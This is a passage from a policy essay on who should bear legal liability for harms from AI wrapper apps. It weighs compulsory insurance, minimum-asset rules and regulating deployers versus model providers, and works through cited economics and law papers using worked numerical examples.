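Insurance could cover the $995,000 that the deployer in the example cannot pay. Suppose the law made him buy $1 million of cover, and an insurer charged only the expected harm. If the insurer could verify his testing, it would charge $1,000 with the tests and $10,000 without them. He would spend a week on testing, because his total cost would be $3,000 instead of $10,000. If he expected to earn only $2,000 from the app, he would drop it, which is the right result when its costs exceed its value to him.

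The result is worse if the insurer can't tell whether he tested the app. It would charge every deployer the same, so testing would no longer lower his bill, and the policy would protect even his own $5,000. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that compulsory cover tends to improve safety when insurers can observe precautions and to weaken the incentive to take them when they can't. Insurers could probably check a fixed set of test questions before a launch, but it would be harder to check an app whose operator can rewrite its hidden instructions the next day.

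A law could instead require every deployer to own $1 million. That would guarantee payment as long as the deployer kept the money, but it would exclude nearly every small developer, including those willing to test their apps and pay for the expected harm. Shavell regards this exclusion as a serious drawback of minimum-asset rules.

An insurance policy for a short-lived app would also have to remain in force after the app closed. Many liability policies cover only claims that arrive while the policy is in force, so if the policy ended with the app, a victim who complained two months later would get nothing. Insurance is also a poor remedy for deliberate fraud, because insurers generally refuse to cover it. Someone would have to check that each deployer has a policy, and the provider could do this before issuing an API key for a public app. That would be simpler than asking a state agency to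 find every new app.

### Should rules apply to deployers or providers?

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares ways to deal with companies that modify somebody else's model. It covers the EU and the UK, but American lawmakers face the same choice.

Governments could directly regulate companies that modify AI models, for example by making them test a modified model for new dangers or report incidents. This puts the duty on the company that made the change. But there are many such companies, they differ widely, and some know too little about the underlying model to judge its risks. A government could instead require the original developer to build in safeguards and restrict what customers may change. There are far fewer original developers, and most are well resourced, but they can't foresee every use and may become too restrictive. The lightest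 option is to explain how existing liability law applies and publish voluntary guidance.

Williams and colleagues recommend guidance now, some duties on original developers when governments regulate them, and targeted duties on modifiers if serious risks remain. The recommendation only partly fits wrapper apps. The paper excludes companies that use a model as it is for a specific purpose, and this exclusion may cover the maker of an app with a short prompt and a payment page. Such an app adds little technical capability, and the danger often comes from how the operator sells it.

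The argument for leaving responsibility with the deployer is reasonable. The deployer chooses the users, writes the instructions and decides what to promise, and the provider may never see those promises, as with the fake dating apps. Providers' contracts already require deployers to indemnify them. This approach works when the deployer can be found and can pay, and it gives an honest company a clear reason to test its own product.

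Regulating only the developer of a general-purpose AI, or only the company that adapts it, can lead the other to do less about safety. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari modelled this mathematically in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) and found that a weak safety standard for the adapting company alone could leave the final product less safe than no standard at all.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that without regulation a provider brings its model to a safety score of 50 and the deployer adds 15, for a total of 65. The law then requires deployers to reach 60. The provider knows the deployer must now make up any shortfall, so it saves money by stopping at 40. The deployer adds the missing 20 points, and the product ends up at 60 instead of 65. A stricter standard, or one that also covered the provider, could avoid this.

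The result depends on how the companies bargain and what safety costs them, so it doesn't show that every rule for deployers will backfire. The danger is greater with deployers who plan to vanish, because they may not add the missing 20 points either. That is a good reason to keep some duties on providers, whatever the law requires of deployers.

### What provider liability would cost

Making providers pay for every harmful app would raise prices. A deployer who spends $50 a month brings the provider $600 a year, while the untested diet app causes $10,000 of expected harm. A provider that recognised the danger would refuse the customer. If it couldn't tell which apps were dangerous, and one in a hundred was like this one while the rest were harmless, it would need to charge every deployer another $100 a year. Victims bear that cost now, so the increase alone is not an argument against liability.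 But 99 deployers of harmless apps would be paying for one careless deployer, and a provider might prefer to drop small customers, while large companies with lawyers and insurance would keep their access.

A provider liable for everything its customers did would have reason to read more prompts, keep logs for longer and refuse to offer zero data retention. These measures could protect the provider from dishonest apps, but people who discuss an illness with an honest app would lose privacy.

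A narrower rule would avoid much of this by making the provider liable for the app's defects only if it couldn't name a deployer whom the victim could sue. The provider would remain liable for defects in its own model. The EU gives some distributors a similar choice. The rule would encourage providers to demand accurate client lists from resellers and to identify their own customers, which requires much less surveillance than reading what the customers' users write.

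Identity checks also have drawbacks, especially for honest people whose documents a provider distrusts. Even an identified deployer may have only $5,000 to pay claims. Compulsory insurance could cover part of the shortfall for paid apps that give health advice or serve children, where serious injury is easiest to foresee. For smaller losses, providers could copy Amazon by paying modest claims themselves when a deployer doesn't respond, then trying to recover the money under the indemnity in their contracts.
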